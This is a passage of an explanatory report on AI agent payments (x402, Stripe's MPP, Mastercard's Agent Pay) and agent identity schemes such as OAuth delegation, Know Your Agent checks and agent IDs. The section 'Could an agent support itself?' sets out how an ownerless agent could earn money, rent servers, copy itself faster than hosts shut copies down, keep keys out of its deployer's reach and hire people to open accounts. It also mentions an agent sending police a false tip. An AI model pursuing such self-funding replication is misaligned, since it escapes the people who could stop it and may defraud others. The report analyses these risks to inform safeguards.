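The data company doesn't learn Anna's name or email address, and it has no reason to run a bot test because it expects software. No bank has to approve the payment, and she gets no prompt on her phone. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase enables AI agent payments for businesses*, Coinbase described a setup in July 2026 in which an agent reads Coinbase's documentation, creates its own wallet and buys from a business. An agent acting without anyone's consent could pay the same way Anna's does.

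Nothing in the exchange checks whether an agent has followed its instructions. If a fault made Anna's agent request the same fares 50,000 times, it would spend $1,000, and every payment would be valid. Her main protection is the wallet's balance. With $20 in it, the agent would have to stop after 1,000 purchases. A thief who copied the wallet's private key could spend the whole $20, and Anna couldn't cancel the key as she would a card. She could only try to move the money out before the thief spent it.

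She also has no card issuer to complain to, so if the seller keeps the two cents and sends nothing, the payment stands. Some sellers on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, offer more protection. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a checkout that holds the buyer's money until the sale is complete. In August, that checkout handled 168,506 authorised payments and made 70 refunds. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, infers that buyers are keeping what they bought, but refunds would also be rare if nobody was checking what the software received.

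### Where somebody can still step in

Someone first has to put stablecoins into the wallet. Anna would probably buy hers from an exchange that, like her bank, runs a KYC check first. Withdrawing them to the wallet can also leave a trail. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced three suspicious wallets back to the exchanges Binance and Gate, which may know who withdrew the money. But Anna can send tokens to any wallet without saying whose it is, and an agent that spends stablecoins it has earned never has to use an exchange.

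Circle can also freeze USDC at a given address, as it did in 2022 with addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned. This works even if nobody else has the wallet's private key, because the freeze applies to the token. It could reach nearly all the money paid through x402, since *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the value of x402 payments was in USDC. *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (TFTC, 2026) points out that sellers and buyers on Base also depend on Coinbase, which controls the blockchain. But before Circle can freeze the money, somebody has to notice the harm and identify the address, and by then an agent may have moved the money to a new wallet.

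Facilitators could act sooner by refusing suspicious payments. One of them, t54, says it assesses the risk of each transaction and offers KYA checks. But as Cloudflare describes the role, a facilitator only has to check that a payment is valid, and sellers can choose which facilitator to use. Strict screening by a few facilitators would still cover most payments on Base, where Ling and colleagues identified 30 and found that the largest handled 63.5% of payments. It is unclear, though, who would have to do the screening. Bitquery found that 20 wallets relayed nine in ten Base payments in August and that one source funded all 20, but it couldn't establish who ran the wallets.

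Limits in hosted wallets are the closest equivalent to the spending caps on card tokens. If a company keeps the private key for Anna's agent, it can refuse to sign payments that exceed $5 a day or go to a seller she hasn't approved. If the agent holds the key itself, nobody else can stop it from signing those payments.

Hodge adds that controls built for human payments work poorly for this traffic. The payments are too small to trigger most value alerts, but there are enough of them to exceed most frequency limits. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but this is voluntary and most don't.

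### How much do agents buy this way?

Published totals for x402 range from millions of dollars to billions. Hodge reports the raw total for three blockchains. The report that Visa commissioned from the data company Artemis excludes test payments and wash trading, in which the same party is both buyer and seller. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites another count, by the research firm Keyrock.

| Source | Period | What it includes | Payments | Value | Average |
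|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to early September 2026 | Known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon, unfiltered | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Without identified wash and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| OpenZeppelin, citing Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | Payments by AI agents, as Keyrock counts them | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
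| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Known facilitators on Base, unfiltered | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | All signed USDC payments of this type on five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | $142 |

Bitquery's total is so large because it includes every USDC transfer of the signed type that x402 uses. The "402" message is not recorded on a blockchain, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks like any other transfer of that type. In Bitquery's count, 88% of the money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Ling and colleagues got $772 million on Base when they counted every transfer of this type, and $44.1 million when they counted only those from known facilitators.

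Hodge's $52.7 million is larger than Visa's $15.0 million for simpler reasons. His period is more than four months longer, and his total includes artificial trading. After he removed payments people made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, $25.62 million remained, which is much closer to Visa's figure. Keyrock found more money than Hodge in a shorter period, so it must have counted payments that he left out.

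Most payments are also smaller than the averages suggest. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. But payments above $1 made up 95% of the value, TFTC reports from earlier Chainalysis data. Visa's article gives the average as a fraction of a cent, which its own totals contradict. That figure would be about right for the median, which Bitquery puts at 0.6 cents on Base in August.

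### Payments that go round in circles

Estimates of artificial trading vary as much as the totals. Around January 2026, Four Pillars (2026) reported Artemis data in which the artificial share had fallen from about 90% early on to 20–30%. Vaughn (2026), in *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, attributes an estimate of about 50% to Artemis in July. Vaughn's other figures are inconsistent. If half of the reported $24 million a month were real, the real volume would be about $400,000 a day, but the same article gives $28,000.

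Ling and colleagues explain their method in more detail. They asked whether a payment reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets, which they identified mainly by shared funding. Of the payments on Base:

- 21.2% were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group.
- 63.8% stayed within a linked group. These could be wash trades or a wallet company's internal bookkeeping.
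- 15.0% went to someone outside any group the researchers had identified.

Three wallets made most of the self-payments, 27 million in total, and then stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025. In another case, a funder supplied 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address sent 98% of the money back to the funder. Such traffic is cheap to produce because facilitators cover the blockchain fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each.

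By value, 54.1% of the payments were fictitious, so genuine trade on Base came to at most $20.3 million. Only $187,861 demonstrably went to outside sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue of services. Genuine trade could be anywhere between these two amounts, since a genuine seller may not be in the catalogue. Visa's adjusted total of 109.6 million payments probably still includes many within a single group, because Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million payments on Base between different groups.

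Even a genuine purchase may come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. Hodge estimates that AI agents made 0.6% to 7.5% of the $25.62 million in payments that remained after his filters, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. The higher estimate includes payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in price. The lower one includes only those who also did this for months and either appeared in a public register of agents or paid more than one seller. Hodge also puts agents' spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which matches the lower estimate.

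As Hodge says, these tests can misclassify an agent as a script if it buys the same service at the same price every day. They can also misclassify a script as an agent if it pays varying prices. Bitquery followed a wallet on Base that had bought something three times a second for 52 days, at 183,820 different prices, always from the same address. The blockchain doesn't show whether an AI model was choosing these purchases.

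Other data suggest that some use is becoming more deliberate. Chainalysis found that the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish news report, covers wallets that paid on at least two days. The share of these that received more money within 30 days of their first funding rose from 70.6% to 89.3% in about nine months. People may be setting up wallets for agents and topping them up, though operators of artificial traffic also do this.

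### Could an agent support itself?

x402 could still pose a safety risk even though volumes are low, because an agent without an owner would need only a few willing sellers. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that such an agent could earn money, pay for its own hosting and keep running after its developer lost interest or disappeared. They consider this possible in the near term but accept that no complete example exists.

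They describe four levels of independence. Today's agents are at level 1, where a person supplies the accounts, computers and money. At level 2, an agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host. At level 3, it copies itself to other hosts, and at level 4, it also rewrites its code and strategies when conditions change. To reach level 2, its expected revenue E[R] must satisfy

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

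The costs on the right are for running the AI model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work.

An agent can already hold money, since it can create its own wallet. Nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level, as Qu and colleagues write, but Circle can freeze the USDC in it. An agent could hold a different token, but nearly every seller in the x402 catalogue wants USDC.

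Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. Qu and colleagues cite an outdated figure, from when the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. If a job pays $100 only when the work is good enough, an agent with the old success rate breaks even if each attempt costs $2.50, and one with the new rate breaks even at $41.30.

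However, an agent that can do paid work may still be unable to collect the money, because a freelance website may require a verified account holder and a bank account. Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, or $1.19 an hour. That is slightly more than the $1 an hour they quote for running one inexpensive model. The money came through publishing platforms, and the example doesn't show that the agent could have collected it without its builder.

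Sellers who use x402 don't need those accounts, but few earn much. The median seller on Base received $2.50 in August, according to Bitquery. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but only 811 different payment addresses. Of these addresses, 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or only occasionally. That is reasonable, especially as models improve and get cheaper. They also warn that crime might be more profitable than honest work, and an agent that made its money from fraud would not need satisfied customers.

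**Buying a model and a server.** Agents can buy answers from AI models with cryptocurrency, for example through OpenRouter. According to CoinTurk's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı*, the founder of t54 says its x402 service is most often used to pay for AI computing, at roughly 50 cents or a dollar per task. For servers, Qu and colleagues mention only "emerging cloud services", without naming one or testing whether an agent could rent from it unaided. Some small hosts accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could probably rent a cheap server.

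Running its own model would cost an agent far more. One H100 chip at the assumed $2.50 an hour costs about $1,825 a month, and a leading model needs several. An agent that buys answers avoids this cost but depends on a company that can cut it off.

An agent that rents its model can copy itself by copying only its code, memory and keys, which is much easier than moving the model's weights as in the AI Security Institute's tasks. Qu and colleagues say that a family of copies persists when new copies start faster than hosts shut old ones down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). If hosts shut down three copies a week, the agent would have to start more than three a week and pay for a new server for each. But the copies might all use the same model company, which could stop them together if it recognised the pattern.

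**Doing without an owner.** *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) extends the idea by having an agent generate a private key inside secure hardware, where even its deployer cannot extract it. The agent would spend its income on computing and storage. If it ran out of money, anyone could revive it with a small payment, as long as somebody kept the blockchain running. Someone would also have to operate the computer and supply the model, because a blockchain preserves the agent's balance but not the running program.

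*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. A wallet automates trading by letting an agent act without human approval, but it doesn't make the agent independent, because operators can still shut down the models or machines it relies on. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread across several providers and countries, so central control makes independent agents rarer but doesn't rule them out.

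Both points are right, but they concern different questions. A determined developer could probably build an agent that runs for some time without further help, and earlier projects have partly done this. Truth Terminal, for example, is a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues note that most of these projects depend on a single source of income, typically selling joke cryptocurrencies. The projects are therefore much weaker evidence that an agent could find customers, replace lost servers and change its business when the income stops.

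For now, an agent with a hidden human backer seems more likely than one that funds itself from its own earnings. The backer can send stablecoins, supply accounts and restart the agent after a failure. An agent with money might also hire people for this kind of help. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents pay people for physical tasks, and someone hired there could conceivably open a verified account for the agent.

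Since such agents may have no owner to punish, Qu and colleagues propose limiting their funds and surroundings. They suggest that courts could freeze an agent's assets and that hosts could watch for unusual automated purchases of computing. They also propose friction for fully automated users and, in sensitive settings, tests that separate people from software. These last two proposals would bring back some of the checks that x402 leaves out.

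### Machine payments with names attached

Payment companies have since launched systems that handle the same small purchases but bring back some of these checks. On 18 March 2026, Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company that Stripe helped create, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). Weiss (2026), in *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*, reports that MPP handles ordinary money and cryptocurrency. On the same day, Visa extended MPP to card payments by agents it calls trusted (Visa, 2026).

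When an agent pays by card through MPP, it uses a Shared Payment Token, which ties the payment to a cardholder. Sellers can receive the money through their existing Stripe accounts, with Stripe's fraud protection, according to a summary on daily.dev. If the agent pays in stablecoins, the seller may be an identified Stripe customer while the buyer is known only by a wallet. MPP therefore allows buyers to be identified but doesn't always require it. Early sellers include Browserbase, which rents web browsers by the session, and a butcher's shop. In its first few weeks, MPP carried about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 payments, an average of 22 cents each, according to Visa.

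Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard announced on 10 June 2026, goes further. Every agent must have a credential, and Verifiable Intent lets other companies recognise it. Participating businesses are verified too. An organisation can set spending limits that the system enforces in software, and Mastercard guarantees settlement by card, bank account or stablecoin. If Anna's agent requested the same fares 50,000 times here, a spending limit could stop it even if it had plenty of money available.

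| | x402 with stablecoins | Machine Payments Protocol | Agent Pay for Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer needs | A funded wallet | A funded wallet, or a token for a card | A credential for the agent and a supported payment method |
| Who is identified | Nobody, unless the seller, facilitator or wallet company asks | The cardholder, if the agent pays by card | The agent and the participating businesses |
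| What can stop overspending | The balance and any hosted-wallet limit | Depends on the payment method | Limits set by the organisation |

Mastercard's announcement describes a design and gives no usage figures. It doesn't explain what an agent's owner must prove to get a credential, or who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing within its limits. The settlement guarantee mainly reassures sellers that they will get their money.

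The three systems may also work together. Coinbase, Stripe and Tempo are among Mastercard's partners, and Tempo says it is working with Mastercard on compatibility with MPP. t54 says its x402 service, which has handled more than ten million payments on the XRP Ledger blockchain, already processes them under Verifiable Intent. A facilitator can therefore add proof of what a user allowed, though x402 doesn't require it.

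Sellers therefore decide how much to know about a buyer. A company that sells fares at two cents has little reason to ask who is behind an agent, since checking the answer could cost more than the sale brings in. A host that rents out expensive chips has more to lose from abuse and can better afford the check.

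## Agent identity: who stands behind the software

A company that rents out expensive chips may want to know whose agent is asking for them, but often it can't tell because the agent signs in with somebody else's credential.

### Shared keys and borrowed logins

The quickest way for Anna to let an agent into her email is to give it her password. The email company sees an ordinary login by Anna, and if the agent deletes a folder, the company logs the deletion under her name. Businesses more often give agents an API key, a long secret code that lets a program use a service. Suppose three employees and two agents share one key to a customer database, and one of them copies every record. The log records only the key, so the business can't tell which of the five did it. To block that user, the business has to cancel the key, which locks out all five.

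*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, finds that if companies apply OAuth to agents unchanged, nobody can reliably work out afterwards who did what. The agent either reuses the user's own token, and so impersonates the user, or holds a broad, permanent key.

Okta (2026), which sells sign-in systems to businesses, says most agents reach company data through permanent keys, one-off OAuth permissions and custom connections. It also reports that only 34% of organisations apply the same security controls to agents as to human workers. This figure is weak evidence of how many agents are badly controlled, because Okta sells a remedy and controls for people may not suit software.

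### How a delegated credential works

OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to their data at another, even when they are offline. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. If Anna's agent needs to read her calendar to find a free weekend, the process typically runs as follows:

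1. **Request.** The agent's software sends Anna to the calendar company's sign-in page, along with its own registered name and the permission it wants, which is to read events.
2. **Consent.** Anna signs in on that page, so the agent never sees her password. She reads the request and approves it.
3. **Limited token.** The calendar company issues a token that works only for reading events. The agent sends it with every request.
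4. **Expiry.** The token stops working after a set time, for example an hour. The agent may also hold a second token that it can exchange for a fresh one without asking Anna again.
5. **Withdrawal.** Anna removes the agent in her account settings, and the calendar company stops renewing its access.

The calendar company enforces the limit in ordinary code. If hostile text leads the agent to try to delete Anna's appointments, the request fails because the token doesn't cover deletion. But if Anna wanted the agent to see only her weekends, the token can't stop it from reading her weekday medical appointments unless the calendar company offers a permission that narrow.

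A service may also need to know whether Anna or her agent made a request, which it can learn from an "on-behalf-of" token. To get one, the agent sends its own credential and Anna's token to the server that issues tokens. The server returns a new token that names Anna as the user and the agent as the party acting for her. An airline that received this token could record that her agent changed the booking.

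Agents can also pass work to other agents, which makes the record longer. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used sign-in standard, would require services to check every handover and reject any that grants more permissions than the previous agent had. If Anna's agent may read and change her bookings but gives a second agent permission only to read them, the second agent can't let a third one change them. *AI Identity* reports that, as of April 2026, no widely deployed token carried a chain of handovers that a service could verify.

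### Agents with an employer

Delegated credentials have advanced furthest inside companies. On 24 August 2026, Okta released Agent SSO at no extra cost to all customers of its single sign-on product, which lets employees use one login for many applications. More than 20,000 organisations have that product. Agent SSO uses Cross App Access, an open extension of OAuth whose design Okta initially led.

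When an agent that supports Cross App Access connects to an application, Okta adds the agent to the same directory as the company's employees and gives it short-lived tokens instead of a stored key. An administrator decides in advance which agents may connect to which applications, so employees no longer have to approve each connection in OAuth's second step.

That is reasonable for data the employer owns. It may also reduce what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop reading them. But employees can't notice that a request looks strange if they never see it.

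Agent SSO mainly establishes which agent is connecting. A company needs Okta for AI Agents, a separate subscription on sale since May, to find unregistered agents, give each one a named human owner or switch one off in an emergency. Okta lists 14 companies with ready-made connections for Cross App Access, including Anthropic, Slack and Notion, but doesn't say how many customers use either Agent SSO or Okta for AI Agents.

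Microsoft's equivalent, Entra Agent ID, became generally available in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), a copy of the release note. Microsoft assigns each agent a sponsor inside the organisation. If the sponsor leaves or changes jobs, the system can transfer the role automatically. Administrators can set separate rules for agents that act for a particular user and for autonomous agents, and can block any agent that the system rates as high-risk. The product also covers agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

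An autonomous agent with a sponsor falls between Anna's agent and an agent with nobody behind it. It might reorder office supplies overnight without anyone requesting the purchase, but the company still knows whom to contact if it orders 500 chairs by mistake.

Both products depend on an employer that controls the directory and usually decides which applications its staff use. The travel website has no such control over Anna's agent. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*, a speaker at the workshop, held by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), said existing systems can support agents that work within one organisation or help users reach their own data. A shop that has never dealt with a particular agent needs somebody else to vouch for that agent or its principal.

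### Digital driving licences at US banks

Governments already vouch for people by issuing identity documents. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*, issued on 8 September 2026, explains how US banks may use digital versions of these documents in know-your-customer (KYC) checks. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, issued the two new answers and one updated answer jointly with staff of four bank and credit-union regulators, including the Federal Reserve.

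The first answer covers only verifiable credentials that describe an individual and are cryptographically linked to one device. The user must unlock the credential with something they know, such as a PIN, or with a physical feature, such as a fingerprint.

The second answer lets banks and credit unions accept a government-issued credential of this kind, such as a state's mobile driving licence, from someone opening an account in a branch or online. The credential must be unexpired, show nationality or residence, and include a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank must have technology that can read the credential, and the bank's identification programme must allow its use. The bank must also consider any signs of fraud in the credential. The rule doesn't require any bank to accept these credentials.

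The updated answer covers electronic credentials in general, including those from private companies. A bank may use private credentials, but it must ensure that the issuer authenticates people to the same standard as the bank would.

FinCEN and the other regulators state that the answers create no new legal requirements or supervisory expectations. The document never mentions AI agents. It gives banks another way to identify a human customer, but no way to accept a program as a customer or to record that a customer has authorized one.

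The answers could still affect agents indirectly. Anna's agent could fill in an account application and pause while she unlocks the licence on her phone. If she had told the agent her PIN and let it control the phone, the bank might not be able to tell which of them had unlocked the licence. If unlocking it required her fingerprint, the agent would find it much harder to do so without her.

Digital driving licences don't help an agent with nobody behind it, because states don't issue licences to software. If a bank accepts photographs of plastic licences, the agent might get through with a fake one. A fake digital licence should fail because the forger lacks the state's private key. But if the bank accepts both, an impostor can choose the weaker check, much as it can on a website that admits agents without a signature.

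### The EU wallet and a World Bank proposal

The European Union is making its system compulsory for more of the parties involved than the US, where a bank can decline digital licences indefinitely. The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app that lets people store official credentials and prove facts about themselves. Under a law in force since 20 May 2024, each member state must offer at least one wallet to citizens, residents and businesses by the end of 2026, according to the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*. Namirial, which sells digital identity services, gives the exact deadline as 24 December and says regulated firms must accept the wallets a year later.

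Some countries will probably miss the deadline. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026. GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* later listed France, Italy and Austria as having live wallets or advanced pilots, and Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Malta among the countries with delays or partial versions.

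In its introductory video, the European Commission shows a user choosing a PIN and says the phone's security features will ensure that only the user has access. This suits an identity document but makes it awkward to delegate to an agent. Anna's agent could ask for proof of her age, but she would have to unlock the wallet herself or give the agent her PIN, which raises the same problem as lending it her password.

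A World Bank white paper deals with delegation more directly. According to Biometric Update, it proposes a Payments Identity Credential that would carry the result of a KYC check from one payment provider to another. The credential would also let users authorize businesses or automated agents to act for them under defined rules. Anna could use it to show a new provider that her bank had identified her and that a particular agent was allowed to spend $400 on her behalf.

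The World Bank expects this to reduce accounts in false names and accounts that criminals use to move money. But if the first provider's KYC check wrongly accepted an impostor, every later provider that relied on the credential could make the same mistake. The proposal is a conceptual model, so nobody knows yet how often this would happen.

### What Know Your Agent would add

Even a perfect digital licence identifies only Anna. KYA proposals would also identify the agent and record what she has allowed. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides the task into five checks:

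| Check | What a firm would ask | Answer for Anna's flight |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and who is legally responsible for it? | The agent company operates it for Anna |
| Capability | What can it do, and with which model and tools? | Search for flights, fill in forms and pay |
| Authority | What may it do? | Book one flight to Lisbon for at most $400 |
| Provenance | Which instructions, data and steps led to this action? | Anna's request, the fares it compared and the booking page |
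| Recourse | Who can stop, dispute or put right what it did? | Anna, the agent company or her bank, depending on the problem |

Gong stresses the difference between an agent's capability and its authority. An agent that can pay $900 may have permission to spend only $400, and an account-level check can miss that limit. If Anna has one agent for travel and another for groceries, her bank may see payments from the same account without knowing which agent made each one or how much each was allowed to spend.

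The $380 flight with a one-hour connection would pass the first three checks. Provenance could help in a dispute by showing that the agent never asked Anna about connection times. Recourse would determine whom she could ask for a remedy, but not whether she deserved one.

Gong also argues that KYA has to continue after registration, because the agent's model, tools and suppliers may change. Low-value payments to approved sellers could go through automatically, while a new seller or an unusual amount would need a person's approval. Firms would need to keep all the evidence together, but Gong finds no common format for it yet.

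Payment companies have begun to work on a shared version. In September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced a collaboration to make their KYA checks compatible. Ant International is Ant Group's global payments arm. The plan has three parts:

- **Traceability.** Each agent would have a link to a verified operator, cardholder or business.
- **Certification.** Agents would have to meet common requirements for security and behaviour.
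- **Monitoring.** The companies would keep assessing agents from data about their identity and transactions.

An agent that passed Visa's checks could then find it easier to join Mastercard's network, although each network would still make its own decisions. The companies plan to work through BuildFin.ai, a platform set up by Singapore's central bank, and their announcement focuses on payments in Singapore.

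The plan covers identity and part of capability from Gong's list. Authority isn't one of the plan's three parts, although Mastercard's Pablo Fourez says in the announcement that merchants and banks should be able to verify that an agent's actions reflect the user's intent. The signed permissions in AP2 and Verifiable Intent could provide that evidence. Traceability also leaves open whom to name. A shop can use a link to the agent's operator to find out which company to call, but not to confirm that Anna agreed to anything.

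The shared framework includes no recourse. etailment's *Gemeinsame Prüfregeln für Shopping-Agenten angekündigt*, a German trade report, notes that the announcement has no technical specification, timetable or certifying body, and doesn't address liability for mistaken purchases. The companies say only that they will explore common principles. An executive at Ant's business technology arm, quoted by Gordon, wants financial firms to ask who an agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorized it. So far, the framework is a plan to answer the first two questions.

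Setting up a register isn't enough to produce useful answers. Gong cites research that found many entries under ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, were placeholders rather than working agents.

### Telling one agent from another

A company may run thousands of agents on the same model, and only one of them may be misbehaving. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an ID for each instance, which is roughly one user's session with a model. The ID would include a unique identifier and information such as documentation about the model, a record of past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created the instance.

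In one hypothetical case, an agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's access token, but that doesn't keep the agent out of the next forum. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, several forums can report it to the company that runs it, and the company can shut down just that agent.

In another case, a criminal's agent creates several more, perhaps through different AI companies, and has them make scam calls. The phone company records each agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The criminal can avoid being traced by choosing AI companies that don't issue IDs, or by running the agents privately. Chan and colleagues suggest that phone companies could require an ID from every agent to prevent this.

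An agent's ID is useful only if services can detect when an attacker has altered a genuine ID on its way to the service, invented one, or attached a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and the issuer's signature protects against invented IDs. To prevent a genuine ID from being attached to a different agent, the issuer also has to tie the ID to what the agent sends.

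South and colleagues focus on proving that an agent has its principal's permission. They propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. The first identifies Anna, the second describes her agent, and the third is a delegation that Anna signs. The delegation refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so another agent couldn't present it as its own. It also contains Anna's limits on the agent, an expiry time, and an address where a service can check whether she has withdrawn the delegation.

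They recommend setting those limits on resources, such as files and accounts, because ordinary software can enforce them. An instruction like "Help with the project" is too vague for software to enforce. An AI model could turn a plain-language instruction into exact rules, for example by listing the project folders and excluding the financial ones, and the user would then approve the list. But the model may get the list wrong, and a user faced with 200 folder names may not notice.

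Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the link between agent and principal to a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the principal's name private and reveal it only for good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

These three papers propose designs, so they don't show how much IDs would reduce fraud. The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments. It suggests that services should still admit agents without an ID, perhaps with limits on how fast they can act, and that requiring an ID makes most sense for large payments and for contacting people.

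### Known sponsors and unpredictable agents

A shop that knows who authorized an agent still doesn't know what the agent will do. Anthropic was identifiable as the operator of the agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip, but that didn't prevent the tip. An ID on the form might have let the police trace the tip to Anthropic themselves, instead of waiting over two months to hear about it, if someone had looked at the tip before it went to spam.

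South and colleagues defend delegation by arguing that limits on an agent's resources still hold when somebody tricks the model, so the agent can do less damage even if its behaviour is unpredictable. These limits protect files the agent can't open and money it can't spend, but they don't prevent harmful actions that its permissions allow, such as submitting a form that is open to anyone.

The other reply is to certify how agents behave as well as who runs them. Chan and colleagues support this in their 2025 paper but warn that certificates can create false confidence when nobody knows how to guarantee an AI system's behaviour. They cite the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dishonest websites may have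 had more to gain from being certified. The payment networks' shared certification could have a similar problem, since the networks earn money when more agents buy things. Outside audits would make it more credible.

A dishonest principal can also hide behind a shell company, which has legal papers but no real business. The framework from Ant, Mastercard and Visa would accept a link to a verified business, and one business could sponsor many agents. If a hypothetical shell company cost $1,000 to set up and sponsored 10,000 agents, each agent's link to a verified business would cost ten cents.

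Banks have dealt with shell companies for years by identifying their owners. US rules have required banks to identify a company's individual owners when it opens an account, as America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements* explains, although FinCEN relaxed this duty in February 2026. KYA checks could require the same information and limit how many agents one owner may sponsor. Without ownership information, a network might ban a fraudulent company and soon readmit its owner under a new name.

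Even a genuine principal can lend out an ID. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues suggests that people would hesitate to do so because a borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. Anna might well hesitate, since she would have trouble booking flights afterwards, but the owner of a shell company who plans to abandon it does not have that reason to refuse.

### Tracking and withdrawal

Honest users also have reason to be wary of agent IDs. If Anna's agent signs in everywhere through one identity provider, that provider can record which shops, doctors and newspapers it visits. An ID that stays the same for months also lets websites combine their records of her agent's visits, much as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues add in the 2024 paper that governments could force AI companies to reveal who their users are, and that companies could use the records to rank customers unfairly.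 The EU wallet has already led to a similar dispute. According to GDPRLocal, privacy groups say that draft rules weaken the protection against tracking in the original law.

Selective disclosure removes part of the problem. It lets the holder of a verifiable credential reveal only some of the signed facts. Anna's agent could prove to a wine shop that she is over 18 and has authorized a purchase of up to $50, without giving her name or date of birth. An identity provider can also give her a different pseudonym at each website, so two shops can't match their records.

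Both methods have limits. The wine shop still needs a delivery address. And if an agent uses a different pseudonym on every forum, the forums can't tell that the same agent is spamming all of them, though detecting this was one of the main reasons for having IDs. A trusted intermediary could link the pseudonyms, but it would then hold the records that Anna wanted nobody to have. Agent IDs can't fully provide both privacy from everyone and tracing across websites, so someone has to decide who may connect the records and under what conditions.

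The same trade-off affects how fast a principal can withdraw permission. Suppose Anna's agent receives a one-hour token at noon and she withdraws her permission at 12:10. If the airline checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the agent can keep changing her bookings for another 50 minutes. Five-minute tokens would cut the longest delay to five minutes but require 12 renewals an hour. The airline could ask the issuer about each request, which would make withdrawal almost immediate but show the issuer each time the agent made one. Or it could download a list of all withdrawn tokens, which protects Anna's privacy but is only as current as the last download.

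Delegation from one agent to another can lengthen the delay. If the first agent exchanges its token at 12:09 for a second agent's one-hour token, the second token lasts until 1:09 unless the issuer ties it to the first. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* recommends time limits and treats reliable withdrawal as essential. Okta promises short-lived tokens but doesn't specify their duration in its announcement.

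Withdrawal also can't reverse what the agent has already done, and a ticket bought at 12:30 may be non-refundable. It doesn't switch the agent off either. Anna's agent would lose access to her bookings and calendar, but if it also had the private key to a wallet, it could keep spending the stablecoins held there.

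## Amazon and United: businesses that refuse agents

Even when Anna's agent can prove its identity and what she has allowed it to do, a business can refuse to deal with it. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from Perplexity and Meta, and United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking its flights without written permission. While Visa, Mastercard and Stripe built new checks so that agents could make purchases, Amazon and United have mostly kept the old arrangement, in which a person does the buying.

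### Amazon v. Perplexity

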